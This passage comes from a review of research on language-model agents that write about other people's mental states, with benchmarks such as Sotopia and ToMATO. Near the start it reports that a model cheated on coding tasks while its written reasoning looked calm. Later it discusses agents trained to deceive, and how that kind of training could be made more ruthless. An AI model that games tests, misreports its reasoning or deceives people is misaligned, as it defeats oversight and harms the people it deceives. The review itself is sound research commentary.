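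Evidence from a model's internal activity is harder to dismiss. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern of activity for each one. When a user described taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more often on programming tasks it couldn't complete honestly. The patterns therefore influence behaviour and are not just a by-product of emotional words.

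These patterns don't make "I feel excited" much better evidence of feeling. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, some of the desperate cheating came with reasoning that read as calm and methodical. So what a model writes about emotion can differ from the pattern driving its behaviour. The patterns also follow a character's emotions when Claude writes a story, and Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotions of the present speaker and the other speaker. An "excited" pattern during Sophia's paragraph could show that the model was using the concept of excitement to write her part, but it wouldn't show that the model was excited. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that Claude experiences emotions.

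Partner-state text does not by itself show that the agent is conscious, even if the agent understands other minds. Understanding that Sharon is frightened means using evidence about her to explain or predict what she does, whereas being conscious, in the sense at issue here, means that there is something it is like to be the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats theory of mind as an ability that a system could in principle have without any experience. Consciousness may not require theory of mind either, since most animals do poorly on theory of mind tests but can plausibly feel pleasure and suffer.

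## What writing mental states does to a conversation

Writing about mental states could improve an agent's conversations even if the agent had no feelings and didn't understand anyone. Hwang and colleagues found that their agents usually scored higher when they wrote about mental states before speaking, and higher again after training. Many of the gains are too large to be noise, but it is much less clear that the agents did better because the text was about mental states.

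### The Sotopia test

The scores come from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a test with 90 scenarios and 40 characters who have personalities, jobs and secrets. As in the blanket scenario, each agent plays a character with a private goal. How much an agent sees of the other character's profile depends on the characters' relationship. Friends see everything except secrets, and strangers see nothing. The conversation ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns.

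A language model then reads the conversation and scores each agent. Hwang and colleagues concentrate on three of the seven original scales:

- **Goal**, from 0 to 10, is how far the agent achieved its private goal.
- **Relationship**, from -5 to 5, is whether the conversation damaged or improved the characters' relationship.
- **Knowledge**, from 0 to 10, is whether the agent gained new and important information.

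The knowledge score doesn't measure how well an agent understands its partner, since a buyer could score well by finding out a car's mileage.

In the main tests, two copies of the same agent talk to each other, and the reported score is the average of their two scores. The full set has 450 conversations, five for each scenario. The hard set has 70, from 14 scenarios in which GPT-4 did poorly.

### How ToMAgent learns

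ToMAgent learns from its own more successful attempts. Hwang and colleagues took conversations from Sotopia-Pi, a related collection of training scenarios, and cut each one off after at most four turns, when the characters were unlikely to have achieved their goals. They then did the following with each fragment:

1. The model writes two alternative paragraphs about the characters' mental states.
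2. For each paragraph, it writes two possible next lines, which makes four pairs of paragraph and line.
3. The software continues the conversation from each pair for up to four turns, with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, playing the partner.
4. Google's Gemini Flash scores how far each character achieved its goal.
5. The software keeps every pair for which the two goal scores average at least 9. If there are none, it keeps the best of the four.

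Suppose the model is playing Keith, the camper who wants to keep the only blanket. In one attempt, he offers to take turns with it, and the judge gives him 8 and Sharon 10. The average is 9, so the software keeps that pair. In another, he talks her out of asking and gets 10 while she gets 3. The average is 6.5, so the software drops the pair unless the other three did worse. The procedure therefore favours compromises over one-sided wins.

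Hwang and colleagues then fine-tune the model on the pairs they have kept. In the notation used earlier, with asterisks for the chosen paragraph and line, training reduces this quantity:

−log P(*m*\* | *H*) − log P(*u*\* | *H*, *m*\*)

The first term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write the chosen paragraph in that context, and the second shrinks as it becomes more likely to follow that paragraph with the chosen line.

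Nothing in this procedure compares the paragraph with what the partner thinks or wants. It also scores the paragraph and the line that follows together, so if Keith's paragraph completely misreads Sharon but his next line happens to be a good offer, the model learns to write both. Hwang and colleagues say they are looking for useful mental states rather than a single true description.

### What prompting does and what training adds

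Hwang and colleagues compared five versions of each model. The table gives the average of the three scores on the hard set, with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no mental-state text | 3.11 | 3.35 | 2.58 |
| Untrained, prompted to write mental-state text | 3.45 | 4.18 | 3.15 |
| Trained on utterances only | 3.52 | 3.83 | 3.13 |
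| Trained on mental-state text only | 3.73 | 4.34 | 3.48 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 4.00 | 4.48 | 4.10 |

The version trained only on utterances speaks without writing about mental states first. The last two versions write the paragraph and then the line.

Prompting accounts for much more of the improvement in some models than in others, with the rest coming from training. In Qwen2.5-7B, prompting alone produced 0.83 of the 1.13-point gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, it produced only 0.57 of the 1.52-point gain, so most of the improvement came from training.

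Prompting mainly helped the characters get on better. For Qwen2.5-7B on the hard set, it raised the relationship score by 1.59 points, from 0.58 to 2.17, but the goal score by only 0.60 and the knowledge score by 0.30. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern. Its relationship score rose from -1.59 to -0.52, so its characters still damaged their relationship on average, but by much less.

On the full set, prompting moved Qwen2.5-7B's goal score from 7.26 to 7.30. The judge's scores typically vary by more than that between runs, so this is best treated as no change. The model may have had less room to improve because many of these scenarios are cooperative and it was already doing well. Training on both texts brought its score to 7.67. The weaker models gained more from prompting. Qwen2.5-3B's goal score rose from 5.25 to 5.93, and Llama's rose from 6.11 to 6.67.

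GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model that Hwang and colleagues did not train, also improved with prompting. Its average on the hard set rose from 3.80 to 4.46, almost the same as the 4.48 of ToMAgent, the trained Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-5-nano scored higher than ToMAgent on achieving goals (6.67 against 6.32) but lower on relationships (1.51 against 2.33). It might therefore be the better choice for a task like negotiating the price of a car, despite its slightly lower average.

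### Other partners and longer conversations

An agent's own copy is an unusually easy partner for it to talk to. Hwang and colleagues therefore also paired their agents with untrained models of four sizes on the hard set and scored each agent separately from its partner.

Most of the benefit of training disappeared when the partner was an untrained model of the same size. When two copies of Qwen2.5-7B talked to each other, training raised the goal score from 5.86 with prompting alone to 6.32. With an untrained Qwen2.5-7B as the partner, the average for the two sides rose only from 5.27 to 5.41, and the agent's own score went from 4.35 to 4.34. Training did help with the other partners, raising the agent's own goal score from 3.84 to 4.39 with the smallest and from 3.77 to 4.14 with the largest.

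Hwang and colleagues write that the 7B agent benefits from a more powerful partner, and its average over the three scales rises from 3.18 with the smallest partner to 3.42 with the largest. But its own goal score falls from 4.39 to 4.14, while the average goal score for both sides rises from 5.23 to 5.86. The partner's goal score must therefore have risen from about 6.1 to 7.6, so only the partner got closer to its goal.

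The smaller agent, Qwen2.5-3B, did worse at achieving its own goal. After training, it scored lower on this than the prompted version did against two of the four partners. Against the 7B partner, its score fell from 4.35 to 3.95. Choosing training examples by the average of the two goal scores could explain this, since it teaches an agent to make concessions without ensuring that it gets any in return.

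ToMAgent's advantage grows as conversations get longer. When Hwang and colleagues raised the limit from 5 to 20 turns, the untrained model's goal score fell, probably because it kept repeating the same argument. The prompted model's score rose slightly up to 15 turns, then fell. ToMAgent's score kept rising, although its training fragments had covered only the first few turns and a short simulated continuation.

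They suggest that ToMAgent may be adapting its strategy over time. But it may just have learned to repeat itself less, which would produce a similar curve. To tell these explanations apart, one could check whether the agent changes course after its partner reveals something unexpected or just says something new each time.

### Fewer emotions, more intentions

Training shifted the agents' mental-state text from emotions towards intentions, while the shares of beliefs, desires and knowledge stayed roughly level. The shift appeared in both sizes of Qwen and in every type of scenario that Hwang and colleagues examined.

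They connect this with a change in tactics. They had Gemini read the conversations of Qwen2.5-3B and list the reasons for success and failure. The untrained model's successes relied heavily on building rapport and making direct requests, while ToMAgent's more often involved compromise, accommodation or a concrete proposal. The untrained model tended to fail by being passive, for example by never raising the subject. ToMAgent failed more actively, by trying and failing to persuade someone, or by putting itself first and ignoring what the other character wanted.

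Selecting for achieved goals would understandably favour sentences like "I plan to suggest we take turns" over "I feel anxious about the cold," because the first specifies what to do next. More surprisingly, relationships also improved. On the hard set, Qwen2.5-3B's relationship score rose from 1.04 with prompting alone to 1.90 after training, even though it wrote less about feelings. The remaining emotional sentences may have been enough, or the judge may rate people who reach an agreement as being on better terms.

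ToMAgent also seems to help most when the characters' goals conflict. Hwang and colleagues sorted the 90 scenarios into 36 of cooperation, 28 of negotiation, 13 of persuasion and 13 of conflict, and found the largest gains in conflict. In every type, ToMAgent did at least as well as the untrained model in at least 75 per cent of conversations. Hwang and colleagues slightly overstate this by saying that ToMAgent beats the untrained model in that share, which includes ties because the lower quartile of the difference was zero.

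### The missing comparison

Any of these improvements might come from simply writing something before speaking, regardless of the topic. Writing a paragraph first lets a model generate more text, restate its goal and settle on a plan before it speaks. To isolate the effect of writing about mental states, a study would need an agent that writes an equally long paragraph about something else, such as a summary of the conversation or a list of practical options. None of Hwang and colleagues' five versions does this.

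The omission matters because the paragraphs contain much more than guesses about the partner. Sophia's idea of starting with a small production, for example, was a plan. She might have proposed the same thing if she had been told only to write a plan, with no reference to anyone's mind.

Imitating good lines does not alone explain ToMAgent's improvement, because the version trained only on utterances scored between 0.48 and 0.97 points lower on the hard set. On the full set, the gap was much smaller for the two Qwen models, at 0.23 and 0.17 points. The comparison cannot separate the effect of training on the extra text from the effect of writing a paragraph before each line, since ToMAgent does both.

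Of the five versions, one was trained only on mental-state text and not on the chosen lines, yet on Qwen2.5-7B it did about as well as the full method. It scored 6.30 against 6.32 for goals on the hard set, and 2.40 against 2.33 for relationships. When Hwang and colleagues had four different models judge the same conversations, this version scored higher on average, at 4.28 against 4.19.

Training on mental-state text improved what the agent said, which could count in favour of such text, but fine-tuning changes the whole model, including how it writes the agent's lines. The improvement also doesn't hold everywhere. For Llama on the full set, the version trained only on mental-state text averaged 4.22, below the 4.41 from prompting alone, while the full method reached 5.15.

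There is good evidence that the extra text and training together help these models in this test. It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from the mental states, but testing just one more version of the agent would give a much better idea.

### Choosing what to say from what the other party knows

*BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran some of the comparisons that are missing for ToMAgent. Its system starts with a list of statements relevant to the conversation, rather than writing a paragraph about mental states. A small trained model estimates whether each statement is true and whether the other party knows it. The system uses these estimates to choose a statement, and a language model turns it into a line of dialogue.

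The choice depends on what the speaker is trying to do. If A is speaking to B, *E* is a statement and ε is a small margin for doubt, both kinds of move require P(*E*) ≥ 1 − ε, so A must be nearly sure that the statement is true. The second condition differs:

- For an "alignment" move, A must be nearly sure that B knows *E*. This keeps the conversation on common ground.
- For an "adversarial" move, A must be nearly sure that B does not know *E*. This lets A exploit what B is missing.

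Suppose Keith is 95 per cent sure that there is a second blanket in the car, and 92 per cent sure that Sharon knows about it. With a margin of 10 per cent, he could mention the blanket as an alignment move but not as an adversarial one.

In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a homeowner tries to mislead a burglar about which container holds a valuable watch. They compared their system with the same language model working alone, with step-by-step reasoning, with a method that has the model reflect on its answers, and with random guesses in place of the estimated beliefs. These are the percentages of games in which the homeowner fooled the burglar:

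| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 52.7 | 47.6 | 36.3 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 58.7 | 63.1 | 35.7 |
| With self-reflection | 59.3 | 54.6 | 44.5 |
| With random beliefs | 59.3 | 52.3 | 41.3 |
| BEDA | 73.3 | 64.8 | 46.1 |

BEDA does best with all three models shown here, and it beat random beliefs by an average of 9.5 points over the seven models tested, so the content of the beliefs mattered. But some of its gain over the model alone didn't require estimating beliefs. Random beliefs account for 6.6 of GPT-4.1-nano's gain of 20.6 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models behind ToMAgent, ordinary step-by-step reasoning produced 15.5 of the 17.2 points. Comparing only the first and last rows would make estimating beliefs look far more important for Qwen2.5-7B than it was.

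A comparison with random beliefs can instead overstate a method's benefit, because wrong beliefs may do harm. In a cooperative mutual-friend game like the one described earlier, GPT-4o-mini succeeded 68.8 per cent of the time alone, 33.3 per cent with random beliefs and 70.4 per cent with BEDA. BEDA's gain was therefore 37.1 percentage points over random beliefs but only 1.6 points over the model alone. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with BEDA than alone.

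Results from the same game suggest that selecting beliefs can matter as much as having them. An earlier method, MindDial, also estimates beliefs but passes all of them to the language model. With GPT-4, it succeeded 76.0 per cent of the time, about the same as with random beliefs (75.1), while BEDA reached 82.5. Like MindDial, ToMAgent leaves the selection to the model, giving it the whole paragraph.

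BEDA works in a much more controlled setting than Sotopia. The researchers supply the list of statements and know what each player has been told, so they can train and check the estimator. Sharon has no such list of what Keith might be thinking. The estimator was right about 90 per cent of the time in the burglar and mutual-friend games, but only 74 per cent in a negotiation over camping supplies, where it had to estimate preferences.

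Finding out what the other party thinks may well be harder than using that knowledge. In *MindGames*, a persuasion task from *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), a player chooses which information to disclose to a target. OpenAI's o1-preview did far better than people when the game revealed the target's mental states, but worse when players had to discover them by asking. In a task like this, a model that writes down a guess about the target's mental states still needs to ask good questions.

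### Doing well without mental-state text

Agents can also do well on Sotopia without writing about mental states. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to produce better lines of dialogue and deliberately left out written reasoning.

Yu and colleagues reward individual lines of a conversation. After the conversation ends, GPT-4o uses the whole of it to rate how much each line contributed to the outcome. In the simplest version, a line's reward is the final goal score multiplied by its contribution, a number between 0 and 1. If Keith's conversation scores 8 and his offer to take turns has a contribution of 0.75, the offer's reward is 6. They compute similar rewards for relationships and knowledge and combine all three. A second model learns to predict the rewards from the conversation so far, and the agent is then trained to produce lines that this model scores highly.

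The trained agent scored 7.17 for goals on the hard set and 8.31 on the full set, with GPT-4o as both partner and judge. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the agent's place. These figures aren't comparable with ToMAgent's 6.32, because ToMAgent had a different partner and judge. Still, a small model can evidently match a much larger one on this test without writing anything about what anyone believes or wants. It may represent such things internally, but this test can't measure that.

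Relationships and goals are closely connected here too. Yu and colleagues rewarded one agent only for its effect on the relationship and another only for progress towards the goal. The first agent's goal score was 7.24, about the same as the second's 7.21. Mental-state text could therefore help an agent achieve its goal mainly by making it more considerate, without the agent working out anything very specific about its partner.

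Written reasoning can also help. Yu and colleagues mention that a method called AMPO reached 7.50 on the hard set, but they consider the comparison unfair because AMPO uses more than 640 tokens of reasoning per line. The same objection applies to comparing an agent that writes a paragraph before each line with one that doesn't.

### Model judges and human raters

All of the Sotopia scores above come from language models. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with people's on 200 conversations, including some with human players. When models played the characters, the correlation was 0.71 for goals, 0.56 for relationships and only 0.33 for knowledge, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When GPT-4 and people disagreed, GPT-4 tended to give higher scores. A model's scores are therefore reasonable evidence of whether a character got what it wanted. They are poor evidence of whether it learned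 anything important, yet knowledge makes up a third of ToMAgent's average.

Hwang and colleagues repeated their evaluation with three more judge models, from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. All four judges scored ToMAgent above the untrained model with no mental-state text, and each pair's ratings correlated moderately, at about 0.6 to 0.7. Their absolute scores differed widely, however. For the same ToMAgent conversations on Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek gave an average knowledge score of 3.04 and Gemini gave 7.21.

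Training also appears less valuable for that model when the extra judges are included. On the hard set, its average score from the four judges rises from 2.97 to 4.06 with prompting, and only to 4.19 with the full training. Gemini scored the prompted version higher than the trained one, 4.80 to 4.70. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, all four judges scored the full method higher than prompting alone.

Hwang and colleagues had three raters check the judge, GPT-5-mini, on 25 conversations, five from each version of Qwen2.5-3B. The raters read the judge's explanation for each score and decided whether it was valid. By majority vote, they accepted 84 per cent of explanations about goals, 100 per cent about relationships and 96 per cent about knowledge.

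This check is weaker than it sounds. The raters did not give their own scores, and accepting a plausible explanation is easier than arriving at the same score independently. An explanation can also be sensible even if its score is a point too high. Five conversations per version were too few to show whether people think ToMAgent does better.

Yu and colleagues collected independent human scores, which should make us cautious about small differences. For goals, GPT-4o gave their full method 7.81 and the version trained on the goal reward alone 7.21, while people gave them 5.89 and 5.80. The order was the same, but the full method's advantage was 0.09 instead of 0.60. Many of the differences between versions of ToMAgent are smaller than 0.60.

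### Newer models and human partners

Hwang and colleagues published their paper in July 2026, but the models they trained date from 2024. This is common in the field. *SAVOIR* (2026) also trains Qwen2.5-7B and uses GPT-4o as its judge, and *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the partner in its main experiments.

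Results with older partner models may not hold with newer ones. *SocialRL* (2026) tests Yu and colleagues' method on the hard set with several partners. The method's goal score was 6.92 with Qwen2.5-7B as the partner but 4.34 with GPT-5.5. A model trained only to imitate example conversations scored 5.17 and 5.11, so Yu and colleagues' more sophisticated training was clearly better with the first partner but worse with the second. They had tried five partners and concluded that their agent was not exploiting the habits of any one of them. ToMAgent could have a similar weakness, particularly since its gains shrank with untrained partners.

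The most recent work uses predictions about other people's minds in more elaborate ways. *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps several hypotheses about everyone's circumstances and mental states. Before speaking, the agent predicts how the others might respond to a proposed line under each hypothesis, and revises the line accordingly. Once they reply, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the actual reply.

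On the hard set, this agent scored 4.49 for goals, compared with 3.44 for the same kind of model answering directly. Foresee and Act, an earlier method that predicts a single next state for a proposed line, scored 3.58, only 0.14 more than answering directly. These results are encouraging for agents that test their guesses against replies, though this agent also does much more computation than a model that answers directly.

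Little of this research has involved people. In every test of ToMAgent the partner was another model, so we don't know whether a person talking to it would find it more considerate or be more willing to agree with it. Zhou and colleagues did have people play the 20 hardest Sotopia tasks with GPT-4, without telling them who their partner was. The people scored 5.95 for goals and GPT-4 scored 4.85. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn, whereas people talking to each other or to GPT-4 used 16.8. It also sometimes opened the bargaining at its own target price, so any concession meant paying more than that target.

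In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a human test. They adapted four other methods for improving theory of mind, two using prompts and two using fine-tuning, and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. None significantly improved performance on tasks such as maths, coding and editing documents with a simulated user. In simulated counselling, the methods raised the empathy score a judge gave GPT-4o from 6.52 to as much as 6.91.

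Gong and colleagues then had 100 people talk about a problem of their choice, such as academic pressure, and rank anonymous replies from the different versions. The participants had no significant preference, so the improvement found with a model judge mostly did not show up in their rankings. Among the four versions of GPT-4o, the original had an average rank of 2.53 and the most popular alternative 2.43, where 1 is the best possible.

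These were different methods and mostly different tasks, so ToMAgent might do better. But prompting produced a similar pattern on Sotopia, where it improved the tone of the conversation more than its outcome. Users may not notice a gain of a few tenths of a point.

### The risk of manipulation

An agent that is better at working out what people want could also be better at exploiting them. Hwang and colleagues warn that people could use this ability to manipulate or deceive others, for example in social media bots, political persuasion and scams. They call for public education and regulation, and recommend that applications identify themselves as AI and avoid human names and avatars.

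BEDA provides evidence for this worry from a burglar game, in which the homeowner succeeds by deceiving the burglar. Estimating what the burglar knew raised GPT-4.1-nano's success rate from 52.7 to 73.3 per cent. Most of us will side with the homeowner, but the method would work equally well for the burglar.

ToMAgent's training also counts whether the partner achieved its goal, which should discourage the agent from simply taking advantage of people. But this doesn't discourage lying if the judge thinks both sides came out well. The goal score also doesn't depend on whether a goal is worth achieving. In one Sotopia scenario, a character wants to injure someone, and an agent playing that character earns a higher goal score the closer it comes to succeeding. Sotopia has a separate scale for breaking social rules and laws, but it isn't used to choose ToMAgent's training examples.

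A developer who wanted a more ruthless agent could also easily remove the safeguard by selecting examples by the agent's own score alone. Hwang and colleagues spent less than five dollars on having Gemini score the training data, and each training session took about four hours on a single graphics processor. Their advice about names and labels is sensible for companies that want to be honest with users, but scammers have no reason to follow it.

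## Whether the written mental states are accurate

An agent can write something false about its partner and have a better conversation because of it. For example, if Keith thinks Sharon is furious with him when she just feels cold, he may offer to share the blanket sooner than if he had read her correctly.

Hwang and colleagues don't try to rule this out, because they are looking for useful mental states. They justify their approach by saying that mental states can have several valid interpretations. That is reasonable when choosing between "worried" and "anxious" to describe Sharon, but much less convincing when deciding whether she is furious or whether she knows about another blanket in the car. They leave closer evaluation of the written mental states to future work, so their scores measure how well conversations went, not how often the agent was right about its partner.

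### How training can favour a false belief

ToMAgent's training keeps a paragraph and the line that follows it if the two characters' goal scores average at least 9. Suppose Sharon is extremely cold but not angry, and the model playing Keith makes two attempts. The lines and scores here are invented:

| Keith's paragraph | Keith's next line | Keith's score | Sharon's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
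| "She's very cold, but she doesn't blame me." (true) | "You could sleep in the car." | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| "She's furious and may never speak to me again." (false) | "Let's take turns, an hour each." | 8 | 10 | 9 |

The software keeps the second attempt and drops the first. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to write, in similar scenes, that a cold friend is furious.

This procedure selects paragraphs that come before successful lines, whether the paragraphs are true or false. It favours true ones only to the extent that they make such lines more likely, which they often will. A buyer who wrongly thinks a seller will accept a very low price may lose the deal, which lowers both scores. But if the buyer overestimates the seller's lowest price and pays too much, the seller's score rises as the buyer's falls, and the average may barely change.

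Many beliefs about Sharon could also lead Keith to offer to take turns. Since the software keeps every pair that reaches 9, it could train the model on two paragraphs from the same point in the same conversation, one in which she is furious and another in which she is calm.

Some attributions come true because the agent acts on them. Keith might write that Sharon is open to a compromise when she isn't, then make such a friendly offer that she changes her mind. The score would be the same as if he had been right from the start.

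### What to compare the text with

To measure accuracy, a researcher needs something to check Keith's sentences against. One candidate is Sharon's private instructions, which are written before the conversation starts. They include her goal and the fact that she is extremely cold, so the researcher can use them to confirm that "Sharon wants to share the blanket" is true. But they don't cover what she thinks of Keith or whether she is angry, and they don't change during the conversation. If Keith persuades her that he is ill and needs the blanket, her instructions will still list sharing it as her goal. A human user has no such instructions to check against.

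Sharon's own hidden text covers more because she writes it at every turn. Shinoda and colleagues used text of this kind to measure how often one character misread the other. Three human raters compared one character's guesses with the other's thoughts in 200 cases and found at least a partial misunderstanding in 51.0 per cent, by majority vote. GPT-4o mini judged 3,000 cases and labelled 46.6 per cent as at least partial misunderstandings.

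Those figures come from conversations in which each character's thoughts, goal and personality were hidden from the other. When nothing was hidden, the human raters still found a misunderstanding in 30.5 per cent of cases. A character who can read another's thoughts shouldn't misunderstand them that often, so either the model misread text it had been given or the raters counted small differences as errors. The 51 per cent is therefore probably too high as an estimate of serious misreadings. It also depends on treating Sharon's hidden text as the truth about her, although the model may have invented her mood while writing it.

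With a human partner, the equivalent would be to ask them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often wrong about the reasons for their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation offer a plausible explanation rather than observing what influenced them.

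This is a serious problem for checking a sentence that gives a reason, such as "she refused because she felt insulted". It is less of a problem for one that only reports an emotion, such as "she feels insulted". Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people generally know more than observers do about their own emotions and plans.

In human annotation, several people read the conversation and decide what Sharon believes or feels, so the check doesn't rely on her own account. However, the annotators have only the evidence that the agent had. If Sharon hides her anger well, they may make the same mistake as the agent, and their agreement would make its false sentence look accurate.

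The remaining option is to check the written mental state against what Sharon does next. Her actions are observable, but, as with ToM-agent's predictions, a wrong guess about her mind can still fit them. The agent's own line also affects what she does. Suppose Keith writes that Sharon is about to walk out, then offers her half the blanket, and she stays. We can't tell whether he was wrong or his offer stopped her.

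The best standard probably depends on the kind of mental state. A character's instructions are a good check on its original goal, and later behaviour is a reasonable check on intentions if the agent hasn't interfered. Researchers can often check knowledge against a record of who has seen or heard what. Emotions are the hardest to check because the main options are the partner's own report and other people's impressions.

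### ToMATO as a test

ToMATO treats a character's hidden text as the truth about that character's mental state. Shinoda and colleagues used the inner speech prompting described earlier to generate 800 conversations, from 160 Sotopia scenarios with five pairs of characters each. They removed the 5.8 per cent that human raters flagged as inconsistent or harmful, leaving 753. They kept a question only if the judgements of both the raters and GPT-4o mini confirmed that its right answer was right and its wrong answers were wrong. About 5,400 questions remained, and 806 of them are about cases where one character misreads the other.

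People answered 87.3 per cent of a sample of 480 questions correctly. The best of the nine models tested in the original paper, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 77.9 per cent overall. The table compares its scores with people's:

| Mental state | What a character thinks, wants, etc. (model / people) | What the other character thinks it is (model / people) | The same, when the other character is mistaken (model / people) |
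|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 82.1 / 87.5 | 69.7 / 87.5 | 62.8 / 84.4 |
| Knowledge | 74.8 / 96.9 | 73.6 / 87.5 | 63.6 / 93.8 |
| Desire | 88.7 / 93.8 | 79.5 / 84.4 | 75.9 / 78.1 |
| Intention | 85.6 / 96.9 | 69.6 / 93.8 | 53.6 / 78.1 |
| Emotion | 82.2 / 93.8 | 74.8 / 81.2 | 69.1 / 71.9 |

Each human score comes from only 32 questions, so a single answer changes it by about three points.

Shinoda and colleagues conclude that desires are relatively easy for models and knowledge is hard. The first column fits this conclusion best. In the other two, this model did worst on intentions.

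People, by contrast, found knowledge one of the easiest states, so the models' difficulty probably doesn't come mainly from ambiguous answer options. The wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other turns, and someone who knows a thing at one turn usually still knows it at the next, so several options could be true at once. That ambiguity should have made the questions hard for people too.

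Both people and the model scored lower when a character was mistaken. When the mistake was about emotions, the model came within three points of people's score, and GPT-4o mini matched it at 72.0 per cent. These cases are hard partly because a reader has to set aside what one character really feels and work out what the other wrongly believes.

Models also did slightly worse with disagreeable characters. On questions about a character's own mental states, Llama 3.1 70B scored 85.0 per cent for agreeable characters and 80.4 per cent for disagreeable ones. An agent might therefore misread someone like Keith more often than a friendlier person.

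### An answer key written by a model

Llama 3 70B wrote both the conversations and the correct answers. If it wrote that Sharon felt frustrated, then "frustrated" is correct, and a person who thinks she sounds frightened is marked wrong. The human score of 87.3 per cent therefore measures how often people chose the thought that Llama had written. A score this high shows that the thoughts usually fit the conversations, but not that a real person in Sharon's position would have had them.

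The answer key may also favour models that write like the Llama model that produced it. The top-scoring model was a newer version of Llama, and Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that comparing Llama models with others is unfair. The highest-scoring model outside the Llama family was Google's Gemma 2 9B, at 75.4 per cent.

For questions about what Keith thinks Sharon feels, the answer key contains Keith's guess, even if he was wrong. The score therefore measures how well a reader can recover that guess, not how well Keith understands Sharon.

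ToMATO is also easier than an agent's task, because readers choose from four thoughts and see the whole conversation, including what was said after the moment in question. An agent has to produce the thought itself, using only what has happened so far. A model with a high score might therefore still describe its partner's mental state inaccurately.

Newer models have narrowed the gap with people. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, report these overall scores:

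| Model | ToMATO score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.2 |
| o3 | 81.7 |
| o4-mini | 79.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2 |

GPT-4o scored about five points below people. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than related models that don't. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well have reached the human score.

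Every model tested still scored lowest on knowledge when asked about a character's own mental state, but when asked about the other character's view, GPT-4o and o3 scored lowest on intentions, at 74.4 and 72.0 per cent.

### Scoring the whole set of beliefs

A correct answer to one question shows little about what else a model would get wrong. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) therefore had models list all of each character's relevant beliefs in a story, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. It used 895 short stories from ToMBench, and its answer key averages 25 facts and beliefs per story.

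The score, called F1, combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's statements that match something in the key, and recall is the share of the key that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model lists 20 statements, the key contains 25, and 15 of the model's statements each match a different one in the key. The model's precision is 75 per cent, its recall is 60 per cent, and its F1 is about 67 per cent. F1 penalises both a model that writes down every belief it can think of and one that lists only a few safe ones.

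Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 61.6 per cent. It scored 78.5 per cent on plain facts from the story but only 52.9 per cent on what characters believed about the world. This may be partly because a model can almost copy the facts from the story but has to work out which characters know them.

The same model correctly answered 80.7 per cent of ToMBench's ordinary questions about these stories. Gemma 3 27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs but last at answering questions, so how well a model lists beliefs does not reliably predict how well it answers questions.

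In one story, Xiao Gang moves a shirt from a box to a drawer after Zhang Wei has left. Llama 3.3 70B answered all six questions correctly, including where Zhang Wei would look. But when it listed the characters' beliefs, it wrote that Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei knows about the move.

In another example, Bohan meets his friend Xiuya's enormous dog and jokes that it is an elephant. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered that he was joking, then listed "Xiuya has an elephant" among Bohan's beliefs. This is the same kind of mistake as taking a roommate's polite compliment about the cooking literally. A model can recognise a joke when a question draws attention to it and still record the joke as a belief. However, the models wrote their answers and lists separately, so we can't tell from the lists how the models reached their answers.

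Bawatneh and colleagues also gave models the beliefs from the key and had them label each one in seven ways, such as whether it was true and how the character had acquired it. One of the hardest tasks was deciding whether a belief was private, shared by some characters or known to all, on which models scored from 56 to 75 per cent. An agent needs this distinction to judge whether it has to tell its partner something or can assume the partner already knows it.

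The exact scores may be inaccurate because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the answer key for all 895 stories. On another 21 stories, Claude's answer keys scored only 72.9 per cent against ones written by people. A model could therefore lose marks for including a correct belief that Claude had left out.

The scores also depend on which model judges whether two statements match. GPT-5 was the judge in the main results. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, scores were 14 to 19 points higher, although the ranking of the models barely changed. GPT-5 agreed with human decisions more often, so the scores it gave are probably more accurate, but Gemini's score of 61.6 per cent still shouldn't be read as the share of beliefs it understood.

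### Tracking a real team

*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, uses six recorded conversations between real people. In each, a searcher walked through a building looking for coloured boxes while a director gave instructions from a slightly inaccurate map. The two could hear but not see each other. Video recordings provided evidence missing from their words.

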